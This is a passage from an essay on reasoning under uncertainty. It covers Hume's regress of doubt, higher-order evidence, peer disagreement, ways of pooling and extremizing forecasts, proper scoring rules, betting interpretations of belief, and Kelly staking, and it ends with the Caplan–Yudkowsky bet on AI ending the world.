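In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, Hume observed that the rules of arithmetic are certain but people make mistakes in applying them. Merchants seldom trust a long column of figures, and a mathematician grows more confident in a proof each time he goes over it. Every judgement therefore needs a second one, about how reliable the person making it is. The second is only probable, so it needs a third, and so on. Hume thought that each new doubt must weaken the original belief a little and that nothing finite can survive endless reductions, so the result would be "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

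Hume said he could find no error in the argument, but he didn't accept its conclusion. He wrote that nature makes people judge just as it makes them breathe, and that after the first step or two of the argument, the mind is straining so hard that further doubts have less effect on it.

The arithmetic is wrong, at least on the usual reading. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, point out that philosophers from C. S. Peirce to W. V. Quine treated the regress as a string of multiplications. The analyst multiplies her 98% by 80% for the first doubt, by 80% again for the second, and so on, so that the result approaches zero. But this assumes that the bill always fails when her judgement is unsound, which leaves out the second half of Ord's formula, the chance that the bill passes anyway. The Hume scholar David Owen noticed that it also gives an odd kind of scepticism,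 because someone who gives the bill a 0% chance of passing is certain that it will fail.

With the fallback restored, each round of doubt mixes the old forecast with the fallback *q*:

new forecast = (1 − *d*) × old forecast + *d* × *q*

where *d* is the size of the doubt. Each round shrinks the distance between the forecast and *q* by a factor of 1 − *d*. For the bill, *q* is 30%.

| Rounds of doubt | Multiplying by 80% each time | Mixing with 30%, doubt always 20% | Mixing with 30%, doubts of 20%, 10%, 5% and so on |
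|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 78% | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 63% | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 50% | 65% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 37% | 74% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% | 74% |

If every doubt is the same size, the forecast sinks to the fallback and stays there. It stops short of the fallback if the doubts shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Doubts of 1/10, 1/20, 1/40 and so on shrink fast enough, but doubts of 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on do not.

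Even this is too pessimistic, because it assumes that every new doubt sends the whole forecast back to the fallback. Doubting the 80% means doubting how reliable the count is, and the count may be less reliable than she thought but still fairly reliable. Atkinson and Peijnenburg imagine a mathematician, Maurice, who adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. Suppose he is 90% sure of the total if his opinion of his own reliability is right, and 50% sure if it is wrong. If the same two figures apply to that opinion, to his opinion of that opinion, and so on, his confidence falls from 90% to 86%, then to 84.4%, and eventually settles at 83.3%, because each layer of doubt lowers it only 40% as much as the layer before.

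With other numbers, further doubt can even raise his confidence. If the two figures are 80% and 30%, and he starts out thinking his opinion of himself is as likely to be wrong as right, his confidence rises from 55% towards 60% as the doubts accumulate. The effect of each extra doubt shrinks to nothing. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius* (the title is David Stove's verdict on the argument), suggest that Hume mistook this for the confidence itself shrinking to nothing.

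The analyst can also stop the regress at the first step. Suppose she is unsure about the 80%, and thinks the count's real chance of being sound is equally likely to be 70% or 90%. Those give forecasts of 77.6% and 91.2%, which average 84.4%, the same as before. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) makes the general point that a probability of a probability can always be replaced by an average over a single joint distribution. Her considered probability already averages over her doubts, so repeating Hume's step doesn't change it. It should change only if she has reason to think it is too high or too low. If her old notebooks show that she habitually overrates her counts, and 65% is nearer the truth, that new evidence should lower her forecast to 74%.

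### Evidence about one's own reliability

Philosophers call what she found in the notebooks higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone is reasoning rather than about the question itself. Their favourite example, from Adam Elga, is a pilot flying to Hawaii who works out from the gauges that there is enough fuel. Ground control then warns that the plane is at an altitude where lack of oxygen impairs reasoning, and that pilots who do this calculation there get it right only half the time. The gauges do in fact show that there is enough fuel. How confident should the pilot be that there is enough fuel?

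Many philosophers answer 50%. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, calls the view behind this answer calibrationism. It holds that a person's credence should equal their expected reliability, assessed without relying on the reasoning in question. That restriction is meant to stop the pilot from replying, "I do have enough fuel, and that's what I concluded, so this must be one of the times I got it right."

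The usual argument for calibrationism compares people to instruments. If a thermometer is right half the time and reads 53 degrees, people should be at most 50% sure that it is 53 degrees, and nobody would use the reading itself to show that the thermometer was working. Roger White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) asks whether people should treat themselves the same way. If they should, it seems they couldn't trust their own convictions over someone else's without a prior reason to think themselves more reliable, though White suggested that this predicament may be less bad than it looks.

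Schoenfield notes that the comparison works only if the reading is the only evidence. Suppose 95% of such flights carry enough fuel, and lack of oxygen has made the pilot's calculation no more reliable than a coin toss. The pilot should then return to 95% confidence that there is enough fuel, as a forecaster who doubts a model returns to the fallback.

Opponents of calibrationism say that it discards evidence. The gauges suggest there is enough fuel and the warning favours neither answer, so the two together should still suggest there is enough. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio goes further in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014), arguing that someone who applies a correct rule is still applying it correctly when misleading evidence suggests otherwise. She adds that a further rule for handling misleading evidence would not help, because people can get misleading evidence about that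 rule too. She can still criticise the pilot who ignores the warning, because ignoring such warnings is a bad habit that will usually end badly.

Schoenfield is sympathetic to calibrationism but thinks it faces a problem. If people should give their conclusions a credence that matches their expected reliability, then someone who badly misreads the evidence counts as rational so long as they had reason to think themselves reliable. The alternative is to assign that credence to whatever the evidence supports, a view that *Respecting All The Evidence* defends in one form. Schoenfield shows how a rule of this kind can correct for the same mistake twice. A parent gives their child an 80% chance of winning a dance competition, then learns that they always overrate their children's chances by 20 points. The parent infers that the evidence supports 60%. A rule that subtracts 20 points from whatever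 the evidence supports would then lower their estimate to 40%, which is absurd.

She avoids the problem by treating calibrationism as advice on how to reason and leaving what the evidence supports to a separate theory. That suits forecasters, who have to decide how to respond to warnings before they know which ones are misleading. It also narrows the disagreement with Lasonen-Aarnio, since both can say that ignoring the warning is a bad policy.

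A forecaster with a long record can measure her reliability instead of guessing it. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe the obvious correction, which is to replace each forecast with the share of events that happened when the forecaster gave that number. If 84% of the bills that the analyst's counts put at 98% passed, she can use 84% without also having to judge how well she knows her own reliability. The method needs many past forecasts and assumes that her accuracy hasn't changed since. She must also make the correction only once, because taking another 14 points off the 84% would repeat the parent's mistake.

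Another puzzle concerns people who doubt whether their credence is the right one. Timothy Williamson introduced it, and David Christensen and Elga each adapted it. Someone glances at a distant clock that has a minute hand but no markings. The hand points to minute 17, and at that distance the best anyone can do is give a probability of one-third each to 16, 17 and 18, so she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the minute is even. But if the hand is really at 16, the best spread is over 15, 16 and 17, which gives an even minute only one-third. The same is true if the hand is at 18. So she thinks the ideal credence in an even minute is probably one-third, half her own. If a reliable source told her that it *was* one-third, though, she shouldn't adopt it, because she would then know that the hand was at 16 or 18 and be certain that the minute was even.

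Elga's solution is to match what the ideal thinker would believe after being told that their credences were ideal. A thinker who learned that their spread, centred on 16, was ideal would know where the hand was. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* replies that the puzzle misdescribes ideal reasoners, who make random errors but never systematic ones. That may rescue the original principle for ideal reasoners, but real forecasters make both kinds of error. Elga's advice also applies to experts, because a forecaster should ask what probability an expert would give if they knew what the forecaster knows before copying the expert's number.

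### When equals disagree

Disagreement is the most common kind of higher-order evidence. *Conciliatory Reasoning, Self-Defeat, and Abstract Argumentation* (Knoks, 2021) discusses two friends who always add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill, split it equally and work out the shares in their heads. Over the years each has been right in half of their disagreements. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. Most people think both should become much less confident in their answers, since nothing suggests which of them slipped. The strictest form of this conciliatory view gives the judgement of an equally informed and equally reliable person the same weight as one's own.

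Its defenders argue that the alternative makes it too easy to think oneself the better judge. Someone who always trusted their own sum could blame every disagreement on the friend's mistakes and, after twenty dinners, conclude that they were better at arithmetic without having checked any of the answers.

Critics reply that intelligent people disagree about nearly every interesting question, so the conciliatory view would leave nobody with firm opinions. The standard answer is that the view applies only to disagreements with people one would have rated as equally reliable on the subject beforehand. Such people are scarce in politics, because people who disagree on one question usually disagree on many related ones too. This answer preserves firm opinions, but it comes close to letting people discount others' views simply because they disagree with them.

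The conciliatory view also has trouble with disagreements about itself. Suppose a conciliator believes in free will, and has one friend who rejects free will and another who rejects the conciliatory view. By her own view, she should give up the conciliatory view, but then she seems to have no reason to give way on free will. Elga would not apply the view to disagreements about itself, and Christensen thinks such cases force anyone to fall short of some ideal. Knoks builds a formal model in which the conciliator can consistently lose confidence in both free will and the conciliatory view, and argues that this is reasonable once beliefs come in degrees. A forecaster can do something similar with a weighted average. If she would say 84% on her own and 57% after conciliating fully, and is 60% sure that she should conciliate, she can say 68%.

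Yudkowsky made the best-known case for sometimes backing one's own model in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He wanted people to ask whether the experts were rewarded for getting the answer right. A trader who spots a mispriced share can make money by correcting the price, so an amateur should rarely expect to beat the market. The Bank of Japan's officials had no such reward for getting monetary policy right. Yudkowsky sided with economists who thought the bank was creating too little money, and he felt vindicated when it changed course in 2013 and growth improved. He also successfully treated his wife's winter depression with far more light bulbs than the standard treatment used.

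Two successes he picked himself are weak evidence of how often people are right when they overrule experts, and on Japan he was choosing between experts. But he also told readers to run experiments, place bets and admit their mistakes, which would in time show them whether they were good at overruling experts. The question about incentives is useful even to someone who usually defers. If the analyst's colleagues think the bill will fail, it matters whether clients pay them for accurate forecasts or they write columns that are more fun to read when a government is in trouble.

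### Pooling the analyst's number with other people's

Suppose those colleagues put the bill at 30%. The analyst's 84% allows for mistakes in her count but not for their disagreement, so it is still an independent impression. She decides to give herself two-thirds of the weight and her colleagues one-third. There are two common ways to combine the numbers. Linear pooling averages the probabilities:

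2/3 × 84.4% + 1/3 × 30% = 66%

Log-odds pooling averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. Her odds are 5.41 to 1, with a log-odds of 1.69, and theirs are 0.43 to 1, with a log-odds of −0.85:

2/3 × 1.69 + 1/3 × (−0.85) = 0.84, or 70%

The gap between linear and log-odds pooling is much wider when somebody is nearly certain. With equal weights, forecasts of 99.9% and 50% pool to 75% under the linear rule and 97% under the log-odds rule. Under the log-odds rule, one person who says exactly 0% or 100% can overrule everybody else.

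Linear pooling suits a disagreement in which only one person has the right picture, much as the arithmetic mean suits a choice between models. It also keeps related forecasts consistent. If the bill can pass with or without amendments, the pooled chances of those two outcomes add up to the pooled chance that it passes. Log-odds pooling doesn't guarantee this.

Log-odds pooling handles new evidence better. If a committee vote triples everyone's odds, the log-odds rule gives the same result whether the analyst pools the forecasts before or after everyone updates. The linear rule gives her 85% if she pools before the update and 82% if she pools after it. For a single forecast in the middle of the range, the rule usually matters less than the weights. Giving her colleagues half the weight instead of a third would take her to 57% or 60%, depending on the rule.

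She should also check where her fallback came from. Her 84% already includes a 30% chance of passing in the cases where her count is unsound. She took that 30% from her own records. If she had taken it from these same colleagues, the linear pool would count their view twice, once within her 84% and once as a separate forecast. Their total weight would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 20%, or 47%, instead of the third she intended. To give them a third, she should mix their 30% with her original 98%, which gives 75% instead of 66%. Double counting also happens, less visibly, if her colleagues got their 30% by reading her earlier forecasts, or if she and they all rely on the same well-connected journalist.

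### Extremizing

Averages can also be too cautious. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar imagine a basket that holds one fair coin and one coin with two heads. Someone draws a coin, and two forecasters each see one toss come up heads. Each correctly says there is a two-thirds chance that it is the two-headed coin. The right combined answer is still two-thirds if they saw the same toss, but it is four-fifths if they saw different tosses, because each head doubles the odds. Any average of the two forecasts is two-thirds, and the forecasts alone don't show whether the forecasters saw the same toss.

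Extremizing means pushing a pooled forecast away from 50% to make up for this. A common method is to multiply the pooled log-odds by a number above 1. In the coin example, the right multiplier is 1 if both forecasters saw the same toss and 2 if they saw different ones. A multiplier of 1.5 would raise the analyst's 70% to 78%.

Extremizing means moving a combined forecast further from 50%. Satopää and colleagues worked out when this should help, using a mathematical model in which each forecaster sees some of the relevant information. More extremizing is appropriate when there are many forecasters, when they know a lot and when they know different things. Forecasts from people who work together or use the same sources need less. In the model, slight extremizing is more likely to help than to harm unless everyone has the same information.

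A pooling formula derived from the model was tested on the forecasts of 44 "superforecasters" in the Good Judgment Project, who answered 123 political questions such as whether France would withdraw troops from Mali.

| Method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Always forecasting the overall rate of 18.7% | 0.152 |
| Linear pool | 0.132 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.128 |
| Formula from the model, which extremizes | 0.123 |

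The extremizing formula did best, but its gain over plain log-odds pooling was small and was measured on only 123 questions. Teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing, which Satopää and colleagues attribute to how much information the members already share.

Forecasters can also differ because of noise, meaning variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. Someone predicting whether two coin tosses will both be heads should say 0% or 50% after learning the result of the first. Someone who learns the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first will also say 0% or 50%, so their forecasts will look just as well informed. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) analysed four years of tournament data and found that training, teamwork and the selection of talented forecasters improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. Averaging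 forecasts cancels noise, but extremizing an average that is still noisy magnifies what remains.

Pushing away from 50% also assumes that the forecasters started there. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two people with separate evidence have each moved up to 20%. Together, their evidence justifies about 36%. Extremizing with a multiplier of 2 would lower 20% to 6%, even though the evidence supports raising it. A forecaster who extremizes should push away from the base rate, which may not be 50% for the bill. The analyst also doesn't know how much her colleagues' information overlaps with hers, so she has little reason to go beyond 70% until she has asked them what they know.

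### Reporting independent impressions

Pooling works best when people form their opinions separately and don't adjust to one another before they report. Suppose people in a line each have a private clue about whether the bill will pass, and each clue is right two times out of three. They announce "pass" or "fail" in turn, and everyone hears the earlier answers. If the first two both say "pass", a third person whose clue points to "fail" should still say "pass", because the other two clues outweigh theirs. So should everyone after that, whatever their clues. Economists call this an information cascade. In this example the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however long the line is. If 101 people announced their own clues instead, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

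Each person in the line is acting reasonably, because they give the answer most likely to be right. Reporting exact probabilities would preserve more information than "pass" or "fail", but only if listeners could tell how much of each number came from other people's opinions. Suppose one colleague says 80%, and another who privately thinks 50% says 65% out of respect for the first. Someone who averages the two stated numbers gets 72.5%, although the two private opinions average 65%.

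Aird cites cascades as a reason to keep an independent impression separate from a considered probability. He tries to feel comfortable reporting his own impression even when experts disagree with it, and to say whether he is giving that or his considered probability. He bases his decisions on the considered probability. For example, his own impression was that a permanent dystopia might be more likely than human extinction. Few people who had thought hard about such risks agreed, so he gave the idea less weight when choosing what to work on. He still told people about it.

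The practice has drawbacks. Commenters on Aird's post doubted that anyone could keep the two apart for long, because opinions picked up from others soon feel like one's own. One suggested that people whose main contribution is sharing opinions should partly ignore what others believe, and accept that their views will then be less useful for their own decisions. Building an independent impression also takes time, and often isn't worth doing when the stakes are low. Another commenter saw little point in checking a doctor's reasoning about medicine for a minor ailment. A listener who misses the label may also mistake an independent impression for the speaker's real belief. Aird argues for the practice from how cascades work, but does not test whether groups that follow it forecast better.

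One reader thought people should often act on their independent impressions too. If everyone in a community follows the same considered view, they may all choose the project that looks best. If they follow their own views, they will divide among projects roughly as their opinions do. They will also understand their work better, and probably care about it more. Aird agreed about understanding and motivation, but not about how people should divide among projects, because they differ in what they are good at. If Alice and Bob each favour a problem that the other is better suited to, both may do more good by swapping. A community can also agree on the odds and still divide its effort among several projects.

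The analyst should give different people different numbers. Someone surveying analysts to pool their views needs her own 84%, because sending the pooled figure would count her colleagues' views twice. The charity director, who has to plan for layoffs and won't ask anyone else, needs the 66% or 70%.

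## Turning a probability into a bet

After averaging her own view with her colleagues', the analyst gives the bill a 66% chance of passing. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the bill passes sells for 50 cents on a prediction market. By her estimate, the contract is worth 66 cents on average, so she expects to make 16 cents on each one. This expected profit does not determine how many she should buy. Someone who watches her buy learns only that she values the contract at more than 50 cents.

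### Belief as a betting price

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined credence as a betting price in the 1920s and 1930s. Their definition gave a meaning to the probability of an event that can happen only once. It also gave a reason for a person's probabilities to be consistent, because someone with inconsistent prices will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose.

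Suppose one contract pays $1 if the bill passes and another pays $1 if it fails. The analyst will buy or sell the first at 66 cents and the second at 44 cents. An opponent sells her both for $1.10. Exactly one of them pays out, so she gets $1 back and loses 10 cents whether the bill passes or fails. If her prices were 66 cents and 24 cents, the opponent would buy both from her for 90 cents and collect $1. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to $1.

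The same trick works on prices for parts of an event. If she prices passing with amendments at 40 cents and passing without them at 20 cents, the opponent buys those two contracts from her for 60 cents and sells her the contract on passing for 66 cents. The payouts cancel, so she loses 6 cents. Prices that obey the rules of probability protect her from this, but they can still be badly wrong. For example, prices of 1 cent for passing and 99 cents for failing are consistent even if passage is likely.

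A forecaster who will bet at their stated probability also gives listeners a kind of insurance. In *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, Zhao and Ermon (2021) describe a patient, Alice, who gains $10 from a medical product if it works and loses $2 if it doesn't. A forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working, so she expects to gain $4. She then makes a bet with the forecaster in which she pays $6 if the product works and receives $6 if it doesn't. With the bet, she gains exactly $4 either way, even if the forecast is wrong. If the true chance is 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average, and if Alice already knew the product was useless, she could take the bet just to collect $6. Zhao and Ermon prove that a forecaster with many customers can keep average losses close to zero in the long run by adjusting later forecasts based on past gains and losses.

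### Where prices and beliefs separate

Eriksson and Hájek describe a Zen monk who has beliefs but no betting prices. Goodman's *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities* cites them as treating credence as a theoretical posit, justified by what it explains. On that view, a credence helps to explain many things, including how a person bets, what they say and how they plan. Goodman adds that the everyday word "confident" may not refer to credence at all. If a coach thinks Petra will win a race, it makes sense to ask how likely he thinks it is that Quinn will win, but odd to ask how confident he is that Quinn will win.

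Another objection is that offering someone a bet can change what they believe. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, argue that whether a person would accept a bet depends on what they would believe after the offer, which may differ from what they believe now. If the leader's chief of staff offers to bet the analyst that the bill will fail, the analyst should suspect that he knows something. Taking a bet can also affect the event. Someone may be 95% sure that they will make no bets this week, but if they bet on it, they lose as soon as they take the bet. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* presents this as a fundamental problem for Ramsey's and de Finetti's approach, separate from the older objections.

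In 2006, the philosophers Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb drew attention to cases in which the size or number of the bets depends on the outcome. They were discussing the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads, and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. Each time, they offer her a contract that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she pays *x* for it, she gains 1 − *x* after heads but loses 2*x* after tails, because she buys it twice. The price at which she breaks even is given by

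0.5 × (1 − *x*) = 0.5 × 2*x*, so *x* = 1/3

Philosophers disagree about whether Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads should be one-half or one-third. Bradley and Leitgeb argued that the price she should pay for a bet cannot settle this, because she should pay only 33 cents for a bet that returns $1 on heads even if her credence is one-half.

Ordinary bets can have the same feature. Suppose a company sells the analyst a contract that pays $1 if the bill fails, but the bill's failure has an even chance of bankrupting the company. She gives failure a 34% chance, but the contract is worth only 17 cents to her. All these cases are reasons not to define belief as a betting price. They are weaker objections to using small bets as evidence of belief, provided the other side has no inside information and will be able to pay.

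### Asking for a probability without a bet

An equivalent lottery avoids the need for an opponent. The analyst chooses between winning $100 if the bill passes and winning $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She might prefer the urn when it has 80 red balls and the bill when it has 50. The questioner adjusts the number until she has no preference, and if that happens at 66, her credence is 66%. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because both options pay either $100 or nothing. The method can go wrong if she cares about the bill itself. If her job depends on the bill passing, $100 will be worth more to her when it fails, so she will prefer the urn even when it has somewhat fewer than 66 red balls.

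A scoring rule assigns a forecaster a penalty after the event, based on the probability they gave. The rule is proper if forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so that a forecast of 66% receives a penalty of 0.34 if the bill passes and 0.66 if it fails. This rule is not proper, because a forecaster with a credence of 66% expects a penalty of 0.449 if they report 66%, but only 0.34 if they report 100%.

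The Brier score avoids this by squaring the distance. If the forecaster believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The term (*q* − *p*)² is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The equation also holds if *p* is the true probability, and *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) uses it to explain how a tournament can rank forecasters although nobody ever learns the true probabilities. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for everyone who answers a question, so differences between scores reflect who was closer to the true probabilities, though luck still matters a good deal. Over 100 questions, a forecaster whose typical error is 15 percentage points beats one whose typical error is 20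 points only about 75% of the time.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln(*r*), where *r* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

| Forecast | Brier, if right | Brier, if wrong | Log, if right | Log, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.116 | 0.436 | 0.416 | 1.08 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
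| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

The two rules penalize extreme forecasts very differently when they turn out wrong. The penalty for being wrong after saying 99.9% is about 2% larger than after saying 99% under the Brier score, but 50% larger under the log score. Suppose a forecaster believes 99% but says 99.9%, and loses $1,000 of a bonus for every point of penalty. The exaggeration costs 8 cents on average under the Brier score and $14 under the log score. An employer who cares about the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% risk should therefore use the log score. However, a single failed forecast of 100% gets an infinite penalty under the log score, which no later forecasts can make up for, so tournaments that use it usually cap the forecasts.

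### Why a sensible price differs from belief

Most people dislike large risks, so the odds they would accept can change with the size of the bet even when their credence doesn't. Suppose the analyst's credence that the bill will pass is 66%. She has savings of $20,000 and values money by its logarithm, so every doubling of her savings is worth the same to her. She would buy or sell a contract that pays $200 if the bill passes at almost exactly 66 cents per dollar of payout. For a contract that pays $20,000, she would pay at most 53 cents per dollar and sell for no less than 75 cents.

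She also has to ask why anyone is willing to take the other side. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an ordinary trader offers her the contract at 50 cents, whether or not the bill will pass. If the bill will fail, there is a further 10% chance that someone on the leadership's staff who knows this makes the offer. An offer is then twice as likely if the bill will fail as if it will pass, so receiving one halves her odds that it will pass, from 1.94:1 to 0.97:1. Her probability falls to 49%, and her expected profit of 16 cents becomes an expected loss of 1 cent.

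In one of Aldous and Bruss's models, a bookmaker with no competitors has customers whose estimates are spread evenly up to 15 points either side of the true probability. If the bookmaker knows the true probability, the most profitable buying and selling prices are 5 points either side of it. If the bookmaker's own estimate has a typical error of 3 points, the most profitable distance rises to 6 points. With an error of 5 points it rises to 10, so a bookmaker whose central estimate is 66% would buy the contract at 56 cents and sell it at 76 cents. Customers can't tell from these prices how much of the gap is due to the bookmaker's uncertainty and how much would be there anyway for profit.

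Delay also lowers the price. If a contract pays $1 in ten years and the analyst could earn 3% a year above inflation elsewhere, the dollar is worth 74 cents today, and a 66% chance of it is worth 49 cents. Prices in long-running markets are therefore a poor guide to what traders believe, especially near 0% and 100%. At those extremes, even a trader who is sure the price is wrong may earn less by betting against it than by leaving the money in a bank.

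In all these cases, the analyst still has a single probability and adjusts her price for other reasons. Other theorists think the belief itself may be a range. De Cooman and De Bock (2021), in *Randomness is inherently imprecise*, follow the statistician Peter Walley in treating the lower end as the highest price a person will pay and the upper end as the lowest price they will accept to sell. If the analyst's range is 57% to 75%, she will buy the contract at 50 cents and sell it at 80, but at 65 cents she will do neither.

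In *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, Hill (2019) argues that the range should also widen as the stakes rise. In one of his examples, someone has seen two draws from one urn of black and white balls and a million from another, and half of the draws from each were black. The best estimate of the chance that the next ball is black is 50% for both urns, but many people would rather bet on the urn they know better. In another example, a person knows that at least 10 of an urn's 100 balls are black, and has seen one black ball in two draws. That person might pay only $1 million for a bet that pays $10 million on black, yet pay much more than 10 cents for one that pays $1. Hill's rule is that the more important a decision is, the more confidence a person should have in the beliefs they use to make it.

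Ordinary risk aversion can explain the $10 million case, since few people can afford to lose $1 million, but it cannot explain a preference between the two urns when the prizes are equal. The argument for averaging over models implies that a single bet on either urn is worth the same. People who prefer the familiar urn are avoiding uncertainty that does not change their chance of winning. Hill regards that preference as reasonable, while a strict Bayesian regards it as a mistake. Ranges also have practical drawbacks. An analyst with a credence of 66% would buy at 60 cents and expect to profit, but one with a range of 57% to 75% would turn the bet down. Her caution could save her money against opponents who may know more than she does. If the charity director only needs to know whether to prepare for layoffs, a range may leave the question open.

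### Prices that add up to more than one

Bookmakers' prices for all possible outcomes usually add up to more than $1, and the excess is their margin. Judd (2018), in *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models*, proposes that scientists also quote such prices to report doubt about their models. He assumes that forecasters who believe their forecasts should be able to take bets on them without going bankrupt. If a forecaster's prices add up to exactly $1, a bettor with a better estimate can almost certainly bankrupt the forecaster in the long run. Judd therefore raises the prices just far enough that a bettor who knew the true probabilities would gain nothing on average.

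The formula is simplest for a bettor who must stake all their money in every round but can divide it among the outcomes. The price of each outcome is then

price = average probability × e^α

where the average is over the values that the forecaster thinks possible, and α measures how much better a fully informed bettor's money would grow, on average, at prices equal to the forecaster's own probabilities. Suppose that before the draws, the forecaster thought every mix of black and white balls equally likely.

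| Draws seen | Price of black | Price of white | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, of which 1 black | 55.8 cents | 55.8 cents | $1.116 |
| 10, of which 3 black | 34.7 cents | 69.4 cents | $1.040 |
| 1 million, half black | 50.0 cents | 50.0 cents | $1.000 |

These prices differ between Hill's two urns, although a probability would be 50% for both. They can also serve as insurance prices. Suppose the analyst quotes 70 cents for passing and 38 cents for failing, and the bill's failure would cost the charity $100,000. The director can cover the loss by paying $38,000 for contracts on failure. The analyst puts the probability of failure at 34%, so the expected loss is $34,000, and the extra $4,000 pays her for the risk that her probability is wrong. Judd advises users not to rescale the prices to add up to $1, because that discards the information about doubt.

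Judd tested the idea on forecasts of sharp falls in temperature at London's Heathrow Airport. A well-informed imaginary bettor played against one forecaster who quoted ordinary probabilities and two who quoted prices with an excess. The bettor lost more bets to the forecaster who quoted ordinary probabilities, but won enormous sums from that forecaster on the rare occasions when an event given a very low probability happened.

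However, Judd's calculations cover only parameter uncertainty. If nobody stirs the urn between draws, the chance of black depends on the last ball, and the excess in the table does not account for this. Likewise, the analyst's prices under the formula would not cover the risk that the leadership never schedules a vote unless her model included it. She would have to estimate that risk herself, as she did with Ord's formula.

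### How much to stake

Once the analyst has decided that the contract is cheap at 50 cents, she still has to decide how many to buy. If she spends all her savings on it, her expected profit is as large as possible, but there is a 34% chance that she loses everything. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed maximising the expected logarithm of a bettor's money, which gives the fastest growth over a long series of bets. At even odds, a bettor who stakes a fraction *f* multiplies their money by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss, so the quantity to maximise is

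*p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

This is largest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. For a contract priced at any *c* below *p*, the formula is *f* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). If the analyst believes the probability is 66% and the price is 50 cents, she should stake 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 32% of her savings, or $6,400 out of $20,000.

Her stake depends heavily on which probability she uses. She would stake 68% of her savings using her independent impression of 84%, but 96% using the raw vote count's 98%. If she staked 96% and the bill failed, she would have $800 left.

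Many gamblers stake half of what Kelly's formula recommends. For the analyst, that is 16% of her money, the same as the full Kelly stake for someone who believes the probability is 58%. Halving the stake always has the same effect as moving the belief halfway to the market price, and 58% is halfway between her 66% and the market's 50%. The table gives the typical growth of her money per bet over a long series of such bets.

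| True chance of winning | Stake 32% each time | Stake 16% each time |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | +5.3% | +3.9% |
| 58% | −0.1% | +1.3% |
| 50% | −5.3% | −1.3% |

If she is right, halving the stake gives up about a quarter of her growth. If the true chance is 58%, her edge is half of what she thinks, and the full stake gives her no growth. Aldous and Bruss derive that, for small edges at even odds, a bettor's growth falls to zero once the perceived edge is twice the true one.

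They also asked whether bettors should shrink their stakes to allow for errors in their own estimates, and in preliminary work found it hard to improve on the plain Kelly rule. But they assumed that a bettor's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The analyst buys only when her estimate is well above the market's, which is when it is most likely to be too high. Halving her stake makes sense if she gave the market price no weight in reaching 66%. If she has already moved her estimate towards the market price, halving the stake as well corrects for the same possible error twice.

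### Bets on the end of the world

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the optimist usually pays first. In a bet announced in January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that does not share human values has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, even if AI has taken permanent control.

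People sometimes read the two-to-one payment as a 50% probability of doom, but this ignores interest. Suppose Yudkowsky could invest the $100 at a real rate of return *r*, meaning the rate above inflation, for the 13 years of the bet. He expects to gain if the investment will be worth more than the expected repayment:

100 × (1 + *r*)¹³ > 200 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2

At 3% interest, the $100 grows to about $147, so he gains if his probability of doom is above about 27%. With no interest the threshold is 50%, and at 5% it is 6%. At 5.5% the investment doubles, so he could accept even if he thought the risk was zero. Caplan made the same calculation from his own side and said he saw the bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

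Even the 27% assumes that Yudkowsky took the bet to make money, and he said otherwise. In a comment under the announcement, he explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016, on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and on Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning. He said he wanted to use Caplan's luck to help the world survive, and warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the world's chances. Other readers pointed out that $100 was too little to demonstrate sincerity, and that the most important question might be whether anyone remembered to pay in 2030. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended.

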